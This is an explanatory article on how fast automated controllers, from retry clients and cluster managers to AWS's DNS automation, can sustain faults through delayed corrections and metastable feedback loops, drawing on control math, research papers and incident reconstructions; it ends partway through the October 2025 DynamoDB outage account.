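# Feedback loops from fast automated agents acting on operational control systems

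## How a correction can keep a fault alive

A correction can prolong a problem if it comes before the last correction has taken effect. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, described a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the taps. A bather who finds the water cold turns up the heat, feels no change, and turns it up again. When both turns take effect, the water is too hot, and the bather then turns the heat down too far for the same reason. The plumbing works, but the water swings between hot and cold because the bather adjusts the taps faster than the temperature can change.

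Programs now make corrections like these across much of the world's infrastructure. They restart servers, move network traffic, trim aircraft and disconnect generators, usually well. Most follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, and most of the documented accidents and outages involve this conventional automation. More recently, companies have begun to give some of the work to programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both kinds of program can act many times before the system responds to their first action.

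An agent is a program that observes a system and acts on it without a person prompting each action. Both a thermostat following a fixed rule and a language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions, are agents in this sense. An agent works in a control loop, in which it measures the system, acts on it and measures the result. How soon a new measurement is worth acting on depends on the settling time, the time the system takes to show the full effect of an action and come to rest.

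A transient fault is a disturbance that would pass on its own, such as a burst of traffic or a brief loss of power. Agents often keep these faults going because they pursue a local goal, the one measure their designers built them to improve, rather than the health of the whole system. For example, an agent whose goal is to clear alerts succeeds when it clears one by restarting a server, even if the restart pushes work onto other servers that are already full.

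### What delay does to a correction

A small calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose a tank of heated water suddenly drops one degree below its target. The only thermometer sits at the far end of a long pipe, so its reading is always ten minutes old. Whoever controls the heater corrects a fixed share of the error that the thermometer shows. Let x be the true error, t the number of corrections so far, k the share corrected each time, and d the age of the reading, counted in corrections. Then

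x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

The new error equals the current error minus a fraction of an earlier error. The same equation holds if the thermometer is fast and the heater is slow, because only the total lag between an error and the effect of correcting it matters.

The error dies out only if

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

In *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this condition to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976) and to later work by S. A. Kuruklis. The proof uses errors of the form λ^t, which shrink whenever λ is smaller than 1 in size. Substituting λ^t into the equation gives λ^(d+1) − λ^d + k = 0, and the error is sure to die out only if every solution λ, real or complex, is smaller than 1 in size. This holds for small k. As k rises, the largest solutions reach size 1 exactly at the limit above. At that limit the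 error keeps swinging by the same amount, completing a cycle every 4d + 2 corrections. Above it, each swing is larger than the one before.

A person in charge of the tank might check it every ten minutes and correct half of the visible error. The reading shows the tank as it was one correction ago, so d is 1 and the limit is 1. Correcting half of the error is well within that limit. At successive checks the error is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and 0.06 degrees. The tank overshoots by a quarter of a degree and then settles.

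An agent that applies the same rule every minute acts on a reading that is ten corrections old, so d is 10 and the limit falls to about 0.15. Correcting half the error each time is more than three times that limit. For the first ten minutes the thermometer shows no error, so the agent does nothing. Then a one-degree error appears, and the agent adds half a degree of heat eleven times before the reading shows the effect of the first addition. About 22 minutes after the original drop, the tank is 4.75 degrees too hot. The agent then overcorrects in the other direction, and by about minute 39 its response to a one-degree drop has left the tank nearly 19 degrees too cold. Real equipment would eventually reach its physical limits and swing between those instead.

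The limit tightens steadily as corrections become more frequent. With the same ten-minute delay, it runs as follows.

| Time between corrections | Age of the reading, in corrections (d) | Share of the error that k must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 0.62 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 0.28 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 0.026 |

For long lags, the limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so an agent that acts twice as often must make corrections about half as large.

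The fast agent stops overshooting if it waits eleven minutes between corrections. Each reading then already includes the last correction, so d drops to 0, the limit rises to 2, and the error halves with each correction. Making smaller corrections also works. An agent that still acts every minute but corrects a twentieth of the visible error, instead of half, brings the tank within a tenth of a degree of the target in about half an hour and overshoots by only 0.06 degrees. The agent that waits takes about three quarters of an hour to get that close and stay there, and the person takes about an hour. A fast agent can therefore settle the tank sooner than a slow one if its corrections are small, but it can't make large corrections faster than the system can reflect them.

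Cloud engineers meet this problem when they let a program add and remove servers as demand changes. Huawei Cloud's *What Is a Cooldown Period and Why Is It Required?* explains that a new server needs two or three minutes to install its software before it can take work. Without a pause, the program keeps adding servers until the load falls, then starts removing them because the load is too low. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such a pause, which lasts 300 seconds by default. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* says the pause is meant to prevent further changes until the effects of the last one are visible. AWS now recommends newer scaling rules, which give each new server a warm-up period instead.

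People can also keep a fault alive by correcting it. In *Thinking in Systems* (2009), Meadows follows a simulated car dealer who wants to keep ten days' worth of cars on her lot. She averages sales over five days before she trusts a change, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. Sales then rise by 10 per cent and stay there. Her stock falls, she orders more, too many cars arrive, she cuts back too far, and the stock swings around its new level. She decides she has been reacting too slowly. Averaging sales over two days makes the swings slightly worse, and making up shortfalls in two days instead of three makes them much worse. When she stretches the adjustment to six days, the swings largely die away.

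The dealer example shows what a simple rule does, but not how often real people follow such a rule. Better evidence about people comes from the Beer Game, a long-standing teaching exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Many players fail to count the beer they have ordered but not yet received, and a brief change in customer demand turns into large swings in orders further up the chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that language-model agents playing the same game may place different orders from run to run, even when customer demand and the state of the supply chain are identical. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will also be good. Unlike the cloud examples above, these results are about AI agents, though they come from a game rather than a working supply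 chain.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A loop can also behave well for months, absorb every small disturbance, and then fail to recover from a large one. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, drawing on years of running large computer systems. A metastable failure is a bad state that sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. They wrote that such failures are far easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper to anyone who builds large systems but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others had long known similar problems. The objection is fair for the general idea, but the paper added a common description for outages that engineers had called by many names, including cascading failures, death spirals and persistent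 congestion.

The best-known example is the retry storm, an overload kept alive by clients that repeat unanswered requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of one. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, and 30 arrive. A client that has had no answer resends its request every four steps. The client is a very simple agent whose local goal is to get an answer to its own request. Resending is the right response to an occasional lost message.

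The server can process five more requests per step than it normally receives. Suppose arrivals double to 60 per step for four steps. The queue grows by 25 requests each step and reaches 100. The server processes 35 requests per step, so a request at the back of that queue waits just under three steps, and no client times out. When arrivals return to 30 per step, the server clears the queue in 20 steps, at five requests per step.

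If the surge lasts ten steps, the queue reaches 250 even without counting retries, and a new request must wait more than seven steps. Its client sends it again before the server answers the first copy. After the surge, only 30 new requests arrive per step, but each brings at least one duplicate, so the server receives 60 or more items per step and can handle only 35. The queue keeps growing, so waits lengthen and clients send more duplicates.

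Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran the model with no surge, with a safe surge and with an unsafe surge. The system recovered from the safe surge, but after the unsafe one the backlog grew without bound and useful work collapsed, even though demand had returned to a level that the server had handled easily before.

Part of the damage is wasted work. The server takes items in order of arrival and does not distinguish a new request from a repeat, so it spends more and more of its capacity on requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore look for remedies in the order and timing of the work. If clients wait longer after each failed attempt, the server has time to clear its backlog. If the server keeps new requests in a separate queue and takes them before the repeats, it can recover without making clients wait longer. The usual emergency measure is load shedding, which means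 refusing some work so the server can finish the rest.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) builds on Bronson and colleagues' account of three states a system can be in. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system copes with its normal load, but a bad enough shock can push it into the failed state. In the failed state, the overload sustains itself even after the shock is removed. The model server, with 30 requests arriving and room for 35, is in the vulnerable state, though its daily performance doesn't show it.

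Huang and colleagues also calculate the load at which the stable state ends. When the damage comes only from extra load, this boundary is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its own reactions can multiply the work. If clients may retry at most twice, one request can become three, and a server with a capacity of 35 is safe against every shock only while fewer than about 12 requests arrive per step. With no cap on retries, as in the model, there is in effect no safe level. Above the boundary, the system's vulnerability depends on how much spare capacity remains, how large the shock is and how long it lasts. A longer shock gives the reaction more time to build.

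Systems spend much of their time in the vulnerable state because few operators want to leave two-thirds of their server capacity unused. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handling 90 per cent of requests, the pair can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. In a common design, the system refills the cache from the database's answers. An overloaded database answers too late, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues.

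Delayed corrections and metastable failures look alike from outside because the agent's reaction maintains the fault in both, but they differ in what sets them off. In the tank, the swings grow whatever the size of the original disturbance. A drop of a hundredth of a degree would have grown in the same proportion as a drop of one degree, so a tester could have found the problem with a small nudge. That kind of test would miss the problem in the retry model, because the system recovers from every surge below the threshold. Only a test near the size of the real shock would reveal the danger, and running one on a live service risks causing the outage. A system can have both problems, so slowing down an agent that overcorrects does not prove that the system would survive a large surge.

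### Predicting the tipping point

Because load tests are slow and expensive, researchers have tried to calculate when a service will get stuck in overload. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a server that can handle an average of ten requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In one simulated run, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue still had not emptied. With about 100 requests waiting, a new one takes about ten seconds to reach the front, longer than the nine seconds its client will wait.

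Alvaro and colleagues reduce the whole system to two numbers, the requests now at the server and the failed requests waiting to be retried. For each combination, their model gives the most likely direction of change. A short queue tends to empty, but once the queue passes a critical length, both it and the number of retries tend to grow. Without retries, there is no such threshold, and in the textbook model the queue tends either to empty or to grow whatever its current length. Because the two numbers leave out a great deal, the researchers adjust the model with data from short simulations. They report that it lets them reproduce such problems within hours instead of weeks, but they still check its predictions by simulation.

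A calculation like this can help during an outage as well as before one. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly. The rule from Huang and colleagues would put the boundary of the stable state at 2.5 a second, because three retries can turn one request into four. Cutting arrivals below that boundary would guarantee recovery from any shock, but it would also mean turning away most requests, when refusing about one in six was enough for this server after this surge.

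*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines such queueing models with simulators and with emulators, which imitate a running service more closely, so that an engineer can refine a prediction step by step. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead look for components that are stable on their own but destabilize one another when connected. All of this work concerns conventional software. A client that retries every four steps is easy to model because its rule is fixed, but a language-model agent would be harder because it may choose differently on each run.

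### What outages up to 2021 looked like

Bronson and colleagues had drawn on simplified cases from Facebook, so it was unclear how common metastable failures were elsewhere. To find out, Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 such failures between 2011 and 2021. Four each were at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and the rest were at other companies and projects. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures.

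Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Hidden software bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, triggered about 45 per cent of them, and surges in load contributed to about 35 per cent. Many had more than one trigger. Among the reports that gave the length of the outage, four to ten hours was the most common range, and one outage at IBM lasted just over three days. Operators used load shedding in over 55 per cent of the recoveries. They also added capacity, restarted servers to empty the queues, or changed the rule that was sustaining the overload.

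In the Twitter case, the feedback loop came from garbage collection, the routine job of clearing out data that a program no longer needs, rather than from retries. Engineers were testing a core service at peak load on a busy day. As its queue grew, the service used more memory and spent more time on garbage collection, which slowed its real work and made the queue longer still. The engineers shed load three times. The success rate stopped falling but stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

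These percentages come from outage reports that companies publish mainly after severe failures. Many of the reports are short, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as plausible but not certain. The survey shows that metastable failures occurred at many organisations and could be very costly, but not what share of all outages they made up. Every case dates from 2021 or earlier, so the survey covers conventional automation.

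### Three claims to test

Real incidents can test the claim that an agent's speed matters relative to the settling time of the system it controls (how long the system takes to steady after a change). Trouble should appear where an agent makes several large corrections within one settling time, and it should fade when someone slows the agent down or shrinks its corrections. Speed alone should be harmless in a system that responds just as fast. The survey contains one suggestive case, the June 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database. A power loss started it, and a short time limit on the messages by which servers confirm that they are working helped to start and sustain the overload. Huang and colleagues think a longer limit would have reduced the load and might have delayed the build-up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents, using the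 example of shopping agents that all move to the cheapest seller, push up the price there and then all move on to the next. The paper describes the speed and scale of such loops as new outside high-frequency trading, but its example is a thought experiment.

Another claim is that local goals keep faults alive. The retry storm fits this claim well, because each client acts reasonably for its own request, but together they bring down the server. The tank does not fit, because its agent had the right goal, the correct temperature for the whole tank, and failed only on timing. An incident therefore supports the claim only if the agent's own measure diverged from the health of the system, for instance if alerts cleared while service got worse.

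The most important claim in practice is that people are more likely than automated checks to notice such a loop and interrupt it. An automated check is a rule or program that approves, blocks or raises an alarm about an action or a measurement. Many checks cover one action or number at a time, and each action in a loop may look correct on its own, but an operator may notice that the same repair has happened five times. However, the car dealer made her swings worse by trying harder, and in several of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied, an automated alarm first alerted the engineers. Engineers also tended to start by fixing the trigger, as if it were still the cause, which does not end a metastable failure.

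The public record may also exaggerate people's role in stopping loops. When an automated check stops a loop within seconds, there is usually no outage and nobody writes a report, whereas the company does publish an account when the check fails and an engineer has to step in hours later. A count of published rescues would therefore favour people even if checks caught most loops. It is more useful to compare what information each had at the time and how long each took to act.

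## A cluster manager that kept putting working servers to sleep

In one metastable failure at a gaming company with hundreds of millions of users, the number of servers kept swinging up and down. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reconstructed the incident from the company's internal post-mortem. It involved a cluster manager, a program that keeps enough servers running to handle the traffic. The cluster manager followed fixed rules, so this is a case of conventional automation.

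The manager controlled a pool of servers called workers. Active workers answered requests, while idle ones waited in reserve. Each active worker regularly sent the manager a heartbeat, a short message showing that the worker was still running. If a worker's heartbeats stopped for long enough, the manager sent it a command to sleep and sent an idle worker a command to wake. This is a form of failover, the automatic transfer of work away from a component that software classifies as unhealthy.

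Then some workers crashed. The manager should have restored the minimum number of active workers, but it repeatedly put workers to sleep and woke them again, so the number of active workers kept rising and falling. This continued after the crashed machines had recovered. Lost or delayed network messages did not cause the swings, and neither the manager's code nor the workers' code contained an obvious mistake.

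This happened for two reasons. An overloaded worker could be too busy to send its heartbeat, so the manager could not distinguish it from a dead one. Waking a worker also took much longer than putting it to sleep, because a waking worker might have to set up virtual machines, for example, before it could take requests, while going to sleep was a simple change of state.

Any check that relies on a timer can flag a slow machine as dead. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, explains that when servers and networks ran at a predictable pace, such a check could remove sick machines quickly and rarely remove a healthy one. Modern servers and networks aren't always that predictable.

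Farahbakhsh and colleagues do not name the platform or report how long the swings lasted and who stopped them, so we can't tell whether people or automated checks noticed the loop first. The incident was probably not isolated, since *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) had already mentioned several instances of oscillation "in our data centers". Haeberlen was then affiliated with the gaming company Roblox as well as a university, but that does not establish which company had the later incident.

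### One turn of the loop

The published account gives no timings, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the company has 40 workers and needs 20 active. The manager replaces a worker after ten seconds without a heartbeat. Waking a worker takes 60 seconds, and putting one to sleep is immediate.

At second 0, five of the 20 active workers crash. The other 15 take over their traffic, which gives each of them a third more work. They keep up for ten seconds and then become too busy to send heartbeats.

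By second 10, the five crashed workers have been silent for ten seconds, so the manager wakes five replacements, which will be ready at second 70. By second 20, the 15 overloaded workers have also been silent for ten seconds, so the manager puts them all to sleep and wakes 15 more, which will be ready at second 80. This leaves the service with no active workers for the next 50 seconds.

At second 70 the first five replacements wake up. Requests have piled up, and five workers must handle traffic meant for 20, so they send no heartbeats. At second 80 the manager puts them to sleep and orders five more, just as the other 15 arrive. Fifteen workers are still too few, so they send no heartbeats either, and the manager puts them to sleep at second 90. The service again has no active workers, with five due at second 140 and 15 at second 150.

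The pattern repeats every 70 seconds, which is one wake-up time plus one timeout. If the crashed machines recover at second 60, they join the idle pool, and the manager wakes them and puts them back to sleep like the rest. The company then has 40 healthy workers, twice as many as it needs, but no more than 15 are ever active at once.

The first correction would have been enough. If the manager had done nothing after second 10, the five replacements would have joined the 15 overloaded workers at second 70 and brought the total back to 20. Instead, it acted again ten seconds after the first correction, which needed 60 seconds to take effect.

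The loop could also be hard to spot in the manager's own records. In the example, the manager orders a replacement for every worker it loses, so 20 workers are always either active or on their way. If the manager counted both groups, its records would show the target as met, even though no worker was answering requests for 50 seconds of every 70. This fits the claim about local goals, because the manager can meet its own target while the service is down.

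### Two sound programs that upset each other

Earlier definitions of metastable failure did not fit this incident well. Huang and colleagues had described it as lasting overload, and Isaacs and colleagues as a self-sustaining collapse caused by congestion. An engineer looking for a queue that stays long could miss a cluster that keeps changing size. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore based their definition on how the components affect one another.

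Their definition starts with a potential function, a number that measures how far a component is from a good state. It must be zero in every good state and positive in every other, and the component's own actions must never increase it. For the workers, it is the shortfall in active workers, which in the example is 20 minus the number active, or zero if 20 or more are active. The shortfall rises from 0 to 5 when the workers crash and reaches 20 at second 20. It falls to 15 at second 70 and 5 at second 80, then returns to 20 at second 90. The manager has its own shortfall, based on the number of workers it counts as active.

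Designers have to choose the function carefully. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use the part of a server's queue that exceeds what the server can clear in one step. The full queue length would never stay at zero, because new requests keep arriving. If a component's own actions increase its potential, they advise splitting the component into smaller parts and giving each its own function.

A component is stabilising if its potential falls to zero and stays there as long as its surroundings behave well. The workers are stabilising because they recover once enough of them are awake to share the load. The manager is also stabilising as long as heartbeats arrive on time.

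Components are compatible if each can settle once the others that affect it have settled. Suppose no more workers crash. If the manager is receiving enough heartbeats, it sends no sleep commands, so the workers do not become overloaded. If the workers are not overloaded, their heartbeats arrive on time, and the manager can wake more workers until it has enough. The manager and the workers are therefore compatible by this definition, which is meant to exclude combinations that could never have worked.

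Compatibility does not guarantee recovery, however. After a crash, neither side has settled, and each may need the other to settle first.

An action is destabilising if, even under good outside conditions, it can increase another component's potential or fail to reduce it when it is already above zero. A missed heartbeat can do this to the manager, and a sleep command can do it to the workers. A metastable fault is a closed chain of components in which each has an action that can destabilise the next. The chain here has only two links, and it had existed since the two programs began working together, even while the cluster ran normally.

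In a metastable failure, such a system keeps leaving its good state indefinitely, even though outside conditions are good. The definition includes oscillation because the system may pass through good states as long as it never stays in them.

### When a fault becomes a failure

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a system of compatible, stabilising components can have a metastable failure only if it has a metastable fault. They prove this by showing that a system without one must settle.

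If there is no closed chain of destabilising actions, at least one component must be free of destabilising actions by the others. Otherwise, one could keep tracing the disturbance back from component to component, and in a finite system this path would eventually revisit a component, forming a closed chain. The other components cannot increase the free component's potential or leave it stuck above zero, and its own actions never increase it, so its potential falls to zero and stays there. It then counts as part of the good surroundings for the remaining components, and the same argument applies to them. Repeating this step brings every component's potential to zero.

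The reverse does not hold, because a system with a fault may still recover, depending on the order in which actions take effect. In the example, the overload ends if the first five replacements arrive before the other workers go to sleep, but continues if those workers go to sleep first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use "scheduler" for everything that sets this order, including queues, timers and operating systems. This is also why changing the order of work can prevent a retry storm.

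In their 2025 paper, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had already proved a weaker result, using a simpler model in which units of work flow through queues. They compared a fresh copy of a system with a copy that had been through a shock, giving both the same inputs from then on. If the outputs can differ forever, the shock has left the second copy in a metastable state.

In one of their examples, when more than five units arrive in a single round, the excess enters a loop of two queues. A spike of six leaves one unit circulating, which adds to the output every second round forever. The team proved that a metastable state always requires a feedback cycle, in which a quantity depends on its own earlier value. But feedback cycles are too common to be much of a warning. Even a plain queue, which has no metastable states, has one because its length depends on its previous length. The 2026 theorem narrows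 the search to cycles of destabilising actions.

That allows a partly automatic check, in which a program tests each pair of components for destabilising actions and a designer then looks for a closed chain. If there were none and the theorem's assumptions held, the theorem would rule out a metastable failure. But the definition is broad enough that an action can count as destabilising when it merely leaves another component's potential unchanged, so the check may flag many systems that would recover without help.

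The theorem also assumes that when several components act at once, the result is the same as if they had acted one after another in some order. Every component must keep acting, and at each step at least one of the components that affect it must act too. The potential functions must include everything that matters, because the check can't detect a link the designer left out. The proof also assumes that a potential that keeps falling will reach zero. This is true of whole-number counts, such as the number of workers or requests, but a quantity that falls by ever smaller amounts may never reach zero.

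### Delaying the sleep command

Because order matters, Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose two rules. Stabilising actions should come first until the system has settled, and destabilising actions should be tentative so that the program can postpone them. In the cluster, waking a worker is stabilising and putting one to sleep is destabilising. The repaired manager wakes a replacement immediately but delays the sleep command until all pending wake-ups have taken effect.

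To guarantee this order, the delay must be longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout, which total 70 seconds in the example. The table compares the original manager with one that waits 75 seconds before it puts a worker to sleep. It uses the paper's assumption that overload ends as soon as enough workers are active.

| Second | Active workers with immediate sleep | Active workers with sleep delayed by 75 seconds |
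| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 70 | 5 | 20 |
| 80 | 15 | 35 |
| 90 | 0 | 35 |
| 95 | 0 | 20 |
| 140 | 5 | 20 |
| 150 | 15 | 20 |

With the delay, the 15 overloaded workers stay in service while their replacements wake up. The cluster has too little capacity for 70 seconds, then has more workers than it needs, and returns to 20 workers when the postponed sleep commands take effect at second 95.

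A delay slightly longer than the wake-up time keeps each worker up only until its own replacement arrives. Suppose the manager found the 15 overloaded workers silent at second 10 and the five crashed ones at second 20. With a delay of 65 seconds, the 15 would go to sleep at second 75, but the last five replacements would not arrive until second 80. The cluster would again be short of workers for five seconds, which could cause more missed heartbeats. Under the proof's assumptions, pending wake-ups finish at most one timeout apart, so adding the timeout to the delay keeps the workers up until the last replacement arrives.

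The repaired manager also needs to record more than whether each worker is active or idle. With only those two states, it may send a wake command to a worker that is already awake and overloaded, which adds no capacity. The new design adds a state for workers that are waking up, one for silent workers that have a replacement on the way and will go to sleep later, and one for silent workers when no idle machine is available. The manager never puts a worker to sleep without first ordering a replacement, so it leaves workers in the last group running and keeps trying to order one until a heartbeat arrives or a machine becomes free.

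This requires the designer to know only how each command affects the number of active workers, not why heartbeats stop. If a silent worker is still active, putting it to sleep reduces that number, whether the silence came from overload or a bug in the heartbeat code. If the worker has crashed, the number has already fallen and a sleep command doesn't change it. Waking an idle worker always increases the number. The proof covers any pattern of worker crashes that eventually ends, so it also covers loops that nobody has yet identified, as long as crashes trigger them.

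The designer still has to know how long waking takes, which was half of the original problem. If wake-ups in the example took 90 seconds, the replacements would arrive at seconds 100 and 110. A manager with a 75-second delay would put the 15 overloaded workers to sleep at second 95 and leave the service with none awake. Waking may also take longer when many workers start at once than it did when measured on a quiet day. A longer delay reduces this risk, but it also keeps a worker that is actually faulty in service for longer.

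The old manager caused trouble by removing capacity faster than it could add it. The repaired one wakes replacements just as quickly but is slower to put servers to sleep. The incident therefore supports the claim that an agent's speed matters relative to the system's settling time, but it doesn't imply that the whole agent has to slow down.

In some systems designers can remove the fault altogether, as with the cache that stays empty because the web server gives up on its overloaded database's late answers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose that the web server never give up on a few randomly chosen requests. The answers to those requests then reach the cache however late they are, and the cache gradually fills. The researchers relied on ordering for the gaming cluster because they judged its fault too subtle for designers to find before an incident.

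### The simulation and the proof

Farahbakhsh and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation of 40 workers under the original, faulty design. They wrote it in Nyx, their own language for such models, with 129 lines for the manager and 116 for the workers. They ran it 1,000 times for 100 simulated seconds each, which took about three minutes in total. Nyx recorded how the two shortfalls changed from one step to the next and averaged the changes into a map of arrows. Some arrows pointed towards recovery and others away from it, and together they showed a persistent oscillation.

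A map like this could warn a designer before the system goes into service, but only if the model includes the link that causes the problem. The researchers had the post-mortem, and they programmed the simulated workers to miss heartbeats whenever too few were active. A designer who didn't know about that link might have left it out, and the map would have shown a healthy cluster. The simulation confirms that the suspected cause is enough to produce the swings, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted the incident.

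The researchers proved that the repaired manager recovers but did not report a simulation or live trial of it. The proof assumes that sleep is immediate and that messages about state changes always arrive. The researchers based the second assumption on the incident, in which commands clearly kept working while the number of active workers swung.

The assumption that overload ends as soon as enough workers are active is harder to accept, since real servers also have to clear the requests that piled up earlier. In the example with the 75-second delay, the cluster is five workers short for 70 seconds, so it falls behind by 350 seconds of one worker's time. The 15 extra workers are active for 15 seconds before they go to sleep, so they can clear 225 of those seconds. If no client gives up and 20 workers are just enough for the normal traffic, about a third of the backlog remains at second 95,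 and some workers might still be too busy to send heartbeats. A delay of about 84 seconds would give the workers enough time to clear the backlog, but the formula doesn't account for a backlog.

### Links that designers leave out

Designers can also miss a link because it runs through the physical world. *Understanding Vicious Cycles in Server Clusters* (Khan, Heo and colleagues, 2011) describes an incident, retold by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, in which an air-conditioning system failed and a server's processor overheated. A thermal manager, a program that protects processors from heat, put the server to sleep. A load balancer, which divides requests among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work. The extra work kept the server too hot, and the cycle repeated indefinitely.

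The thermal manager responded to heat and the load balancer to apparent spare capacity. Each did its own job but made the other's problem worse. They affected each other through temperature, which designers of server software rarely model. A search for feedback loops would have missed this one unless somebody had thought to include temperature.

The ordering rule is also harder to apply here, because running an overheating processor for another minute might damage it, while keeping an overloaded worker awake that long does little harm. It would probably be safer to stop the load balancer from sending work to a server that the thermal manager has just put to sleep.

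Software can help engineers find such loops in system logs. Khan (2012), in *Troubleshooting interactive complexity bugs*, developed a tool that searches logs for chains of events that tend to accompany failures. Khan later extended it to find repeating patterns in data-centre software, which may indicate a self-reinforcing loop. Automated checks can therefore examine several actions together. However, this tool was built for troubleshooting, and finding a loop in logs afterwards is easier than stopping one while it runs.

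### How common such loops are, and how fast

The gaming company's confusion over missed heartbeats resembles a failure in Hadoop, a widely used open-source system for storing and processing large amounts of data. *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems*, by Qian, Fan and colleagues, describes the failure, which occurred in a cluster of 600 storage servers, where one server could hold more than 10,000 blocks of data. A central server kept track of the blocks and listened for heartbeats.

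The central server missed one storage server's heartbeat and marked that server's blocks as needing new copies. It then prepared thousands of copying requests in the same part of the program that received heartbeats, so heartbeats from other servers had to wait. The central server declared some of those servers dead too, which created more copying requests, and eventually the whole cluster crashed.

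The timeout was one minute, which should have left time for a second attempt, but a separate bug limited how often storage servers could resend a heartbeat. The developers fixed that bug, made the central server faster, and stopped it from ordering unnecessary copies when a supposedly dead server came back. Qian and colleagues found that none of these changes would have been enough alone.

The researchers searched 13,455 bug reports from 13 open-source projects and found 33 such loops. In 60 per cent of them, the error-handling code interfered with normal work and so caused further errors. Typically that code lacked the information to distinguish a genuine fault from a side effect of an earlier repair, which was also the gaming platform's problem. Developers regarded 27 per cent of the fixes as workarounds rather than complete solutions. The researchers searched for phrases such as "vicious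 cycle" and "feedback loop", so they could have missed loops described in other words, which makes the study a weaker guide to how often these loops happen than to what they have in common.

It also suggests that operators may have too little time to act, even if they recognise the pattern. In 55 per cent of the cases, one round of the loop could set off several more, so the damage grew rapidly. Qian and colleagues estimate that the Hadoop loop could bring down a cluster within a few timeouts, or a few minutes at the intended setting.

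People have nevertheless stopped a loop of this kind. Qian and colleagues describe an earlier outage of Amazon's block storage service, which keeps copies of customers' data on several servers. A brief network failure cut some servers off from their copies, so those servers began making new copies elsewhere. The requests for new copies exposed a timing bug that crashed more servers, which led to more copying. The loop ended only after engineers disabled the copying by hand and added capacity.

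## Amazon's outage of October 2025: automation that engineers had to switch off

Amazon's engineers had to switch off automation again in October 2025 to end an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. It began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a group of data centres that many companies rent. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reported problems at Coinbase and Signal and with Amazon's doorbells and speakers. AWS posted its first public notice about 23 minutes after the outage began.

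AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a chain of three failures. A widely used database lost its network address, then the system that manages AWS's servers became overloaded, and later the load balancers kept taking working machines out of service. All the programs involved followed fixed rules, so the outage is evidence about conventional automation, not about language-model agents.

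### An empty address record

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of AWS's own services use. A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. The addresses belong to hundreds of load balancers in the region, so the DNS records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine fails.

Two programs keep the DNS records up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and the share of traffic each should receive. The Enactor applies the plan by changing the records. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate availability zones (isolated groups of data centres within a region), so that one can carry on if the others fail.

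In a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained how the copies take turns. Before an Enactor changes an address, it takes a lock that keeps the other two out. If the lock is already taken, the Enactor backs off and tries again later. The lock ensures that only one Enactor writes at a time, but not that its plan is recent. An automated check was supposed to ensure that. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor confirmed once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. Enactors usually finish quickly, so the result of the check was usually still true when they changed the records.

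That night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual. While it waited, the Planner kept writing plans and the other Enactors kept applying them. One of them finished applying the newest plan and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the database in that region disappeared. Anyone who looked up DynamoDB got an empty answer instead of an error message.

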